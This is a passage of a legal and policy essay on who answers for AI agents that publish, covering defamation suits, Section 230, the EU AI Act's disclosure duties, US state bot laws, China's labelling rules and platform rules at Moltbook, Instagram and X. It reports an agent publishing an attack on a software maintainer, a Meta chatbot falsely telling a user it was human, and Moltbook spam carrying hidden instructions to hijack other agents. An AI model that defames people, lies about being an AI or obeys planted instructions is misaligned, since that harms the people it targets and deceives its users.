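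In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. Delaware lets a suit proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win, and Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. Among the stranger ones are that Google's own AI admitted giving falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and admitted to a bias that Google had deliberately engineered. Chatbots' statements about their own workings are unreliable, and Adams held only that she could not rule these out before any evidence had come in. The letters are a firmer basis for the suit, since they may show that responsible people at Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the court in that case had ruled after seeing the evidence, including what warnings the user had received.

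For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question. It is still undecided whether Starbuck can prove who received the statements and who at Google knew.

The two suits from June 2026 concern Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of fraud. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities, and he settled with the SEC. According to the complaints, Google's AI and xAI's Grok told users that a federal court had also held him responsible for fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy compares this to ordinary libel suits against newspapers that overstate what a document alleges. Agents that research people online could easily make the same mistake, and readers may find it harder to spot than pure invention because the sources are real.

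In all these disputes, the company that ran the AI also showed the text to the reader. Ada's developer only sends text to the illustrator's server, and the illustrator's software publishes it. A defamation claim against the developer looks weaker because the developer cannot take the post down and may never learn that it exists. The developer can still train the model to refuse some requests, and it can cut off an account after a complaint.

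Product liability may fit developers better. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that plaintiffs could call an agent defective because it lacked guardrails, did not require approval for high-stakes actions, or had not been tested for foreseeable misuse. Volokh has also argued that private figures could recover proven damages for negligent design. Such a claim would fit a company that supplies a complete agent, as Meta does with Muse, better than one that sells access to a model and lets the operator set the permissions.

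### Platforms that carry the post

In the United States, the social network that hosts Ada's post is probably not liable for it. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Brown (2026) credits this provision with making search engines and social media possible. A platform generally keeps this protection even if it ignores a complaint from the victim.

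It covers Ada's post only if the post comes from somebody other than the network. The statute's definition of a provider, as Lawfare explains, includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the post can have another provider even though an agent is not a legal person. The illustrator wrote the character file, chose the subject and set the schedule. That makes the illustrator at least partly responsible for the post, so the network can treat it as the illustrator's content. The same would apply to GitHub and MJ Rathbun.

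These words also limit operators' protection. Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so an operator might claim to have merely passed on text that the developer's model wrote. That argument fails if the operator is even partly responsible for the text.

A platform has a weaker defense against liability if it supplies the AI. Lawfare distinguishes an image that a user makes elsewhere and posts on X from an answer that X's own Grok generates on the site. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), platforms keep their protection when they neutrally deliver user content, but may lose it when their tools evaluate, transform or generate content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. That early ruling rested on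 untested allegations and does not bind other courts.

Section 230 does not require a chatbot to be the sole speaker of its output. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* rightly objects that a chatbot is not, because its training data comes from elsewhere and its answers depend on what users ask. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissing Starbuck's suit.

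Moltbook, the network for agents, is a harder case. JD Supra's *Social Links* asks whether a service designed to generate conversation autonomously is hosting speech or creating it, and notes that humans posing as agents would make it more like an ordinary platform. The answer may depend on the instruction file that agents fetch from the site. If the file only gives general directions on how to post, the agents' operators are probably responsible for the content, but a direction to attack a named person would make the platform partly responsible.

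European Union law gives complaints more weight. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for its users' illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it removes the content promptly after learning of it. The service must offer a way to report content, and a report gives it knowledge of the content if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Ada's rival could send proof that it owns the designs, but a report about Shambaugh's supposed motives would be much harder for a platform to judge. The exemption does not apply if the user acts under the platform's authority or control, which could matter if a company's agent posts on the company's own network.

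On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI search summaries that had linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The publishers complained twice in early February, but a search on 10 February returned much the same text. Google argued that it was only a host, or at most a search engine that has to act on clear complaints. The court ruled that the summaries were Google's own statements, because Google alone controls the system and the text contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It barred Google from repeating the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

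The court also rejected the defence that users know to check AI output, because many people read only the headline. The decision is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal, Connor reports for the broadcaster DW. If the reasoning holds, it would help the host of Ada's post, because the host neither wrote the text nor controls the agent, and would count against the illustrator.

### Liability for the words or for the risk

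HIIG leans towards holding people responsible for creating or running the agent. It calls this system responsibility, as opposed to content responsibility, which is responsibility for a particular statement. Two readers of The Shamblog used guns to draw much the same distinction. One paraphrased the operator's excuse as "I only pulled the trigger, but didn't look". The other thought what the operator did was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it.

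American defamation law is mainly about content, so an operator's liability depends heavily on what it knew about each sentence. A risk-based rule would start from the decision to let an agent publish. In its strictest form, the rule would make the operator liable for any defamatory post, however careful the supervision, much as an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

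There are good arguments for strict liability. Proving negligence depends on records, most of which are on the operator's own disk. Strict liability would make those records less important, and operators would no longer benefit from not reading what their agents publish. The operator also chose to run the agent and gets whatever benefit it brings, while the victim had no say. The Munich court had a related concern, that a victim would have nobody to sue if a false claim existed only in the AI's text and the company behind the AI was not responsible for it.

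In the United States, however, the Constitution is a serious obstacle to strict liability. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability without fault for defamation. Later cases leave some doubt about whether this rule covers purely private matters, but a dispute over AI in open-source software is plainly of public concern. Classifying the agent as a dangerous activity would probably not avoid the rule, because the injury would still come from what the words mean. Strict liability would also treat an operator who reads every draft the same as one who reads none, and it may lead cautious operators to delete true criticism as soon as someone threatens to sue.

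English law comes closer to the strict model. A libel claimant does not have to prove fault, and a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it. A serious-harm requirement and several defences limit these rules, and publishers manage to work under them, but critics have long complained that wealthy people use English libel law to silence reporting.

For American operators, a narrower rule seems better than strict liability. Courts could presume negligence when an operator lets an agent publish claims about named people without anyone reading them first, and let the operator rebut this by showing that other safeguards were adequate. This would remove most of the advantage of leaving posts unread without penalising operators who take care. It would do little for public figures, who would still have to prove that the operator had serious doubts about a post it had never seen.

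## Laws that require an agent to say it is an AI

Defamation law helps only after a post has done its damage. Disclosure laws apply earlier, by requiring somebody to tell people they are dealing with an AI before they decide how far to trust it. The broadest is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Some US states have narrower laws, mostly about selling and advertising, and China requires labels on AI-made content. Under these laws, a customer learns that Ada is a program but usually not who runs it.

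### The EU's duty to inform people

The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider is a person or organisation that develops or commissions an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Article 50 is short, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, provides the detail. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

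Article 50(1) requires the provider of a system that interacts with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. The Commission sets out four conditions for this duty. The system must be an AI system, which excludes a fixed out-of-office reply. It must be intended to interact, so that a person and the system can each respond to the other. The interaction must be direct, so the duty does not arise if an employee drafts a reply with an AI tool, properly reviews it and sends it. The system must also interact with at least one human, so exchanges purely between machines don't count.

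Ada's replies to customers clearly meet these conditions. Its morning post is one-way on its own, but the Commission counts AI content that elicits a human response. The Commission's list of covered systems also includes "AI bots on social networks and media" and coding agents. MJ Rathbun fitted both descriptions, though it published its attack almost six months before the article applied. The illustrator could not avoid the duty by arguing that a human could check Ada's replies, because the Commission does not accept the mere possibility of review as an excuse.

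The company behind a customer service bot knows that the bot will talk to customers, but the maker of a general-purpose agent may not know whether it will email a person or call another program. The Commission addresses this by having the provider design and instruct the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. The Commission also wants agents to disclose the person on whose behalf they act, which is much more than the usual disclosure that they are AI.

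Providers can choose the form of the notice, but it must be clear and reach people no later than their first interaction. One prominent notice per person is usually enough. Riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with children, probably need reminders, and the system must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks. A notice only in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, or the bare word "assistant" is not enough. A line in Ada's profile looks risky because a customer who meets Ada in a comment thread may never open the profile. A label on Ada's first reply to each person would be safer.

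A provider can skip the notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, taking account of everyone likely to encounter the system. A coding assistant available only to professional developers would qualify. General awareness that bots exist is not enough. The crustacean emoji on MJ Rathbun's profile are presumably not enough either, because only people who know OpenClaw would understand them. The strict reading seems right, since *AB 410 (Wilson)*, a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell human social media posts from a bot's.

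### Marks and labels on content

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the marks. Providers can use watermarks, metadata or other techniques, alone or together. Whatever they use must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Standard editing, such as grammar correction, and text that passes only between agents need no mark.

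The Commission also excludes source code. If MJ Rathbun repeated its February campaign today, its article about Shambaugh would need a mark but its code would not. Text is the hardest content to mark well. Copying a paragraph into a new page strips the metadata, and paraphrasing can weaken a watermark hidden in the choice of words.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 50(4), which requires labels that people can see or hear. They must label deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include realistic people who could exist. Ada's drawn portrait therefore needs no label, but a photorealistic picture of a woman called Ada probably would. So would a generated product image that made a poster look better than the print the customer receives. Works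 that are evidently artistic or satirical also need disclosure, but in a way that does not spoil them.

The other duty covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. It doesn't cover ordinary product descriptions, and probably doesn't cover Ada's design tips. An accusation that a rival shop sells stolen designs is less clear, because the Commission counts economic and cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate as matters of public interest.

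Such a text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must cover the substance and include at least some fact-checking, so a spelling check is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The Commission also says that the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find. The illustrator could not claim the exception for posts that nobody had read.

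Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to meet the article's marking rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The duty to inform people applied to them from 2 August, as it did to all other systems.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two, so if Ada's illustrator turned over €40,000 a year, the fine could be at most €1,200. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, while the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the authority still has to find the operator.

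### Is a hobbyist a provider, a deployer or neither?

Suppose MJ Rathbun's operator lived in the EU and started the same "social experiment" today, at home and without pay.

This person would probably not be a deployer. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if it brings regular economic benefit or is otherwise part of a trade, business or freelance occupation. It says the deployer's duties don't apply to individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. An unpaid hobbyist would therefore not have to label an agent's article, even one on a matter of public interest. Ada's illustrator, who sells posters every day, is clearly a deployer.

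Providers have no such exemption. The definition covers individuals and systems supplied free of charge, and the Commission's examples include an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use. It is harder to say whether a hobbyist has developed an AI system at all. Someone who subscribes to Muse has not, because Meta supplies it complete. An OpenClaw user has combined a framework, a model, a set of tools and a character file into a system that nobody else has put together.

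Article 50 does not expressly apply to general-purpose models, only to systems built on them, so a company that only sells access to a model can argue that it did not provide the agent. The OpenClaw project could argue that it publishes a free component. The Commission exempts open-source components unless they are themselves AI systems, and OpenClaw does nothing intelligent until someone connects a model. Both arguments may be good, and if they succeed, the operator is the only candidate left.

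However, installing a program and writing a page of instructions is closer to ordinary use than to development. The definition also requires the provider to put the system into service under its own name or trademark, and an operator who used a dead zoologist's name might argue that the name wasn't their own. A court would probably resist that argument, because accepting it would reward people for hiding their identity.

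The guidelines give no example of a person who assembles an agent at home. Such a hobbyist is probably not a deployer but may be a provider, and the more of the system they built or changed, the stronger the case that they are a provider. If a court decided otherwise, and also accepted the arguments of the model developer and OpenClaw, nobody would be legally responsible for making the agent disclose that it is an AI.

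The EU duties also apply to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output, though the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use alone should not trigger them. They also apply to a deployer outside the EU who posts a deepfake on the open internet.

### California's bot law and the attempt to widen it

California has had a bot law since 1 July 2019, which Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* describes as the first in the United States. It is much narrower than Article 50. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the purpose is also to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does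 not violate it.

A prosecutor would struggle to use this law against Ada's illustrator. Leaving "AI" out of a profile might suggest an intent to mislead people about what Ada is, but it does not show an intent to deceive them about the content of a message. The case would be much stronger if Ada told buyers that she had painted every poster by hand. The law does not cover MJ Rathbun's article, because it was not selling anything or seeking votes.

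In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson tried to drop the intent test. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), her bill would have required a bot to say it was a bot in its first communication with a person, answer truthfully if asked whether it was one, and not try to mislead anyone about this. It would have applied to bots that a reasonable person could take for human, with a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

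The second requirement deals with a weakness of labels, which is that a chatbot can contradict them. The committee quotes a test by the magazine WIRED of a Meta chatbot called Max, modelled on the chef Roy Choi. A notice under Max's picture identified it as AI, but when WIRED asked Max directly, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" A user could reasonably have believed the answer over the label.

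The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a requirement covering every bot, including harmless ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both points debatable. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that constitutional protection weakens as an AI acts more independently of human expressive choices. It also noted that courts review disclosure requirements more leniently than bans, and that the bill left bots free to discuss anything. It conceded that a person who carefully shapes a bot to express their own views may have a stronger claim.

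The committee has the stronger argument when the agent is like Ada, whose operator has not read most of its posts. An operator who relied on free speech would have to present the agent's words as their own expression, which would be awkward if somebody then sued them for libel.

The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410*, the Senate's appropriations committee held it on 29 August 2025, which usually kills a bill.

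### Newer American laws

California's 2026 laws deal with particular uses of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that it requires large businesses to disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot, and to try in good faith to connect anyone who asks for a human within 15 minutes, or else to book an appointment. It applies from 1 January 2027 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, written before the final amendments, listed penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. Ada's illustrator is far below the revenue threshold, but the marketplace that hosts Ada's shop may exceed it.

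The California AI Transparency Act covers AI-made content. It was due to start in January 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 August, according to Morrison Foerster. The state then rewrote the act through SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September. Under the revised act, providers must embed hidden data in images, video and audio where technically feasible, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The data include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking content.

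SB 1000 removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so a hobbyist who builds an image generator and opens it to Californians may now have to comply. It also dropped the requirement that providers offer users a visible label. The embedding rule does not cover text, so it would apply to Ada's poster art but not to Ada's written posts.

Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who makes an advertisement that they know contains a "synthetic performer" to disclose this conspicuously. A synthetic performer is an AI-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any particular real performer. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A video of a lifelike Ada holding up a poster would need the disclosure, but a cartoon version would not.

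California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1050, in 2026. Unlike New York's law, it covers audio-only advertisements (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

Laws in Utah and Maine fit a small shop better. Utah requires a business to disclose its AI when a customer clearly asks, and members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk dealings. Maine's 2025 law prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it is not. Maine's rule would apply to Ada's silence without proof that the illustrator meant to deceive, and it is probably the best American model for agents that sell things.

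No federal statute generally requires an AI to identify itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but it would have to show that the AI's failure to identify itself was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. A national rule does not look close. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation. The firm also notes that California's latest AI and privacy laws, apart from one protecting children from companion chatbots, leave enforcement to public authorities, so Ada's customers could not sue under them.

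### China's labelling rules

China gives platforms more of the responsibility. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. Companies that offer generative AI must visibly label content that could confuse the public and add hidden metadata that includes the provider's name or code. Users who publish AI-made content must declare it.

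Platforms then check what people upload. If the metadata show that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there are no metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the content shows signs of AI, the platform labels it as suspected. A platform may therefore label an agent's content even if the operator doesn't disclose AI use, whereas under Article 50 a platform that only hosts the content has no duty to label it.

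China also requires online services to verify the real identities of users who publish. Readers learn from the label that Ada is an AI, while the platform, and through it the authorities, learn from the registration who runs the account. This solves much of the attribution problem, but it sacrifices anonymous speech, and ordinary customers still do not see the operator's name.

### What Ada's illustrator would have to do

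The table assumes that Ada reaches customers in each place and that the illustrator runs a small business.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What | When | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | The provider, possibly the illustrator | That Ada is an AI and, under the guidelines, whom it acts for | By the first interaction with each person | National authorities |
| EU, Article 50(2) | The provider of the system that generates the content | Machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video | On every covered output | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
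| EU, Article 50(4) | The illustrator, as deployer | A visible label on deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | When someone first sees the content | National authorities |
| California's 2019 bot law | The illustrator, if the intent test is met | That Ada is a bot | No fixed time, but clearly and conspicuously | Mainly public prosecutors, through unfair competition law |
| California, AB 1609 | Nobody, as the business is too small | Nothing | From 2027 for large businesses | Public prosecutors |
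| California, SB 1000 | The maker of the image, video or audio generator | Hidden data on the content's origin | When the system creates or alters content | State and local authorities |
| New York | The illustrator, if an advertisement shows a lifelike artificial person | That the performer is synthetic | In the advertisement | State authorities |
| Utah | The illustrator | That the customer is dealing with AI | When the customer clearly asks | The state's consumer protection division |
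| Maine | The illustrator | That Ada is not human | Whenever a reasonable customer could be misled | The state attorney general |
| China | The AI service, the illustrator and the platform | Visible labels and hidden metadata | On creation and publication | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

A short sentence at the start of each conversation saying that Ada is an AI would satisfy most of the rules about interaction. Complying takes so little effort that an operator who leaves the sentence out either does not know the rules or has a reason to hide the AI.

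### Does disclosure change what people do?

The best-known experiment suggests that companies have a commercial reason to hide that an agent is an AI. In a 2019 study in *Marketing Science*, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either a voice bot or a human. When the bot did not say it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was following much the same script.

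Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported a similar finding in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year. About 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Each person played against a human or a bot, and the researchers told some players the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots presented as human got more cooperation than real humans did. That advantage disappeared when players knew they faced a bot, and even many cooperative rounds did not make them more willing to cooperate with it.

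These results count against the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's claim that transparency fosters trust and does not discourage people from using AI. But both experiments are old. In the sales study, customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, and people now use chatbots far more than they did in 2019, so the drop may well be smaller today. Even a much smaller drop would tempt an operator like Ada's to keep quiet. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, because if it were voluntary, honest sellers would lose customers to those who did not disclose.

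Labels on published text seem to have less effect. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as labelling a headline false. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, telling some that the writer was an AI, some that it was a human expert, and others nothing. The arguments moved opinions by about 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this, though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

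So a label may make customers hesitate to buy from Ada but still leave readers persuaded by what Ada writes. People might be more careful with accusations against a named business than with policy arguments. But Ada's rival should not expect the words "posted by an AI" to undo much of the harm, and courts should be slow to repeat the Georgia court's assumption in *Walters* that warnings about AI stop people from believing what it says.

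### A label without a name

Nobody in the matplotlib dispute was misled about MJ Rathbun being an AI agent. Shambaugh closed its pull request because it came from an AI, and the agent complained publicly about how maintainers treated AI contributors. Even with that disclosure, Shambaugh had no idea whom to hold responsible.

Most disclosure laws would leave him in the same position. Some deliberately keep the operator's identity out of the record. The European Commission explains that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. SB 1000 generally bars the checking tool from revealing personal information it finds in a file unless the person agrees. One good reason for these limits is that a watermark that named the user would also expose a dissident who made a satirical picture.

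The Commission's guidance on agents is the main exception. It calls for agents to disclose the person they act for, because people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. If providers followed this, Ada would have to tell customers about the illustrator. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI, so a court might decide that the guidance goes beyond the law. The guidance does not specify whether a legal name or an address is necessary. An operator who controls the character file can also delete the instruction to disclose.

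The exception for edited text also makes a name public, because someone has to accept editorial responsibility publicly. An operator who prefers to stay anonymous can label the text as AI-generated instead.

Older rules for automated telephone calls show that a law can require disclosure of both an artificial voice and the business using it. In California, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a live person must introduce such a call, give the business's name, address and telephone number, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the message, and disclose any artificial voice. Requiring both disclosures from every AI agent would be constitutionally risky in the United States, where the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A rule limited to agents that sell things, which would cover Ada's poster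 shop but not MJ Rathbun's blog, would have a better chance because courts allow more regulation of commercial speech.

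## Rules of social networks and code hosts for agent accounts

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so a platform may require an operator's name to open an account. Few platforms require operators to name themselves publicly. Most allow automated accounts, hold the account holder responsible, and rely on the holder to disclose the automation.

### Moltbook and the claim by tweet

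Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, went further than most in linking agents to people. Humans could read the site, but only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote. Each agent needed a human owner with an X account. According to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), the owner had to claim the agent by posting a tweet like "I'm claiming my AI agent", naming the agent and the site. Moltbook then showed the owner's X handle on the agent's profile, so readers could at least see which X account had claimed it.

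That account might reveal very little about its owner. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* collected recent tweets from 15,552 owner profiles, and for about 31% of them it found only claims of this kind. Some of these people may tweet rarely, but a new X account with a made-up name would have worked equally well.

Moltbook's original terms were five short rules. According to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, they made agents responsible for the content they posted and expected humans to monitor and manage their agents. The content rule was no use to victims, because they could not get redress from an agent.

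Meta bought Moltbook in March and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr (Fortune, 2026). Under new terms introduced within days and quoted by AiNews, agents have no "legal eligibility" to use the service, and users agree to be "solely responsible" for their agents and "any actions or omissions". AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* adds that this applies whether the agents act "autonomously or otherwise". Owners still had to sign up through X, according to DigitalToday, although Meta competes with X.

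Under the new clause, an owner can no longer use the excuse to Moltbook that the agent acted on its own. But the terms are a contract between the owner and the platform. A stranger whom an agent defames is not a party to that contract and still has to find the owner and prove a claim under ordinary law. Meta also can't use the word "solely" to cancel a liability that the law places on Meta itself.

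### Why a claim did not prove authorship

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's code, which anyone can inspect in a browser, contained a database key. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not set those limits. The researchers could see 1.5 million agents' access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Moltbook closed the holes within hours of hearing about them.

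An agent proves its identity to the site by sending a token. Anyone who had an agent's token could post as that agent, and 404 Media reported at the time that outsiders could do this to every agent on Moltbook. Wiz also changed an existing post without logging in, to prove that it could. While the database was open, a post might therefore contain words that neither the agent nor its owner had written, and nothing on the page would have shown it.

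Even with the database fixed, owners could still post to the site by hand, because they also had their agents' tokens. Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from "a human with a script". Wiz also found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, because nothing stopped a person from registering agents in a loop. Many of these agents never did anything. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* notes that the site automatically created an agent whenever an owner registered, and many owners never set theirs up.

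The tweet showed that somebody with access to an X account had accepted an agent as theirs, but not whether the agent, the owner or an intruder wrote a given post. Under the new terms, responsibility is the same whether the agent or the owner wrote it, which is probably the terms' best feature. Responsibility can change if an intruder wrote it, but an owner blamed for an intruder's post would need Moltbook's access records to prove innocence.

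### How many of the posts were human?

Scott Shambaugh's figure that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots goes back to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which measured something narrower. Li looked at when agents posted during the site's first two weeks. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and that human prompting would make those intervals less regular.

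The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a coefficient of about 0.16. Another agent with gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 1 hour and 17 hours has the same average, but a coefficient of about 1.6. Ning Li called agents below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group, and the rest in between.

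The 54.8% is therefore a share of frequent posters, not of activity, and it excludes the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times. As Shambaugh suspected, "human-influenced" also includes owners who prompt a real agent, some of whom may only have been testing the software. The study states that it cannot distinguish such prompting from deliberate manipulation.

An agent can also post at uneven intervals without human involvement. The timer makes it check the site, but it may or may not post after each check. If it posted at random after one check in ten on average, its coefficient would be about 0.95, just below the human-influenced group. The coefficient would be higher if the agent ran on a laptop that its owner closed at night.

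Ning Li had no sample of posts known to be human or automatic, so he used Moltbook's shutdown after the breach as a test. Every agent needed new credentials when the site reopened, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li interprets this as evidence that human-run agents came back first. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he attributes a jump in the autonomous share after the restart to timer-driven agents coming back before the humans did. He also describes the shutdown as lasting 44 hours, but the times he gives, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart.

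Its best-known finding, that no viral topic started with a clearly autonomous agent, is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six originators could be classified by timing. Because 15.3% of agents were in the autonomous group, four agents picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time. One of the topics has more direct evidence of staging. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that humans exploited the site's weak security to fake a post in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language.

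The study makes it hard to treat Moltbook posts as the spontaneous output of agents, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many of the posts humans wrote.

Moltbook added a test for posters in February. The instructions for the agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describe it. After an agent submits a post or comment, the site may return an arithmetic problem written in words and broken up with stray symbols. The agent has five minutes to answer, and ten failures lead to suspension. A correct answer suggests that the poster has access to a language model, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the post or comment.

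*When Agents Talk* (2026) found that humans got past Moltbook's agent verification test and ran large spam campaigns, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents. Moltbook also briefly suspended the account eudaemon_0 for failing the test, though it is very likely automated, according to *Autoreflection* (2026). The account had written 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the one before.

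### What the larger platforms require

According to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, an Instagram account needs an "AI-generated profile" label if the person it features "was generated or substantially created with AI". Instagram introduced the label in May 2026 as "AI creator", a voluntary label for accounts that mostly post AI-made content. On 31 August, it renamed the label and began penalising accounts that should have it but don't. If Instagram detects such an account, it notifies the account and may stop recommending it in places such as Reels and Explore. The account holder can restore recommendations by adding the label or winning an appeal.

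Instagram said it made the rule because people dislike "seeing a profile that seems human, only to find out later" that it is not, as quoted in Social Media Today's *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* (2026). The rule therefore depends on whether a profile seems human and has little to do with who or what runs the account. It does not cover other accounts full of AI content, according to TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026). A human who writes every caption for an invented model needs the label. Ada probably does not, because its portrait is a drawing, even though software writes its posts. Ada would need the label if the illustrator replaced the drawing with a realistic photograph of a woman. The label would not name the illustrator in either case.

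X comes closer to asking for a name. Its developer policy requires bots that use its programming interface to "clearly indicate what the account is and who is responsible for it". An operator can do this with X's automated-account label, which marks the profile as automated and links it to the account that manages it. Moltbook used the same kind of link, which is weak because the managing account can be pseudonymous. Under X's general terms, which ConductAtlas records, users are responsible for whatever they post, including "inputs, prompts, outputs". X can suspend accounts that break its rules and cut off access to its programming interface.

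Operators switch on the automated-account label themselves. In November 2026 X showed a label that does not depend on operators. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a system that detects and labels AI-made posts, and explains how AI was used and why it flagged the post. Creators can dispute the label, and X hopes to train the detector on their objections. The labels apply to single posts, so a reader would learn that Ada's post is AI-made but not that an agent runs the account.

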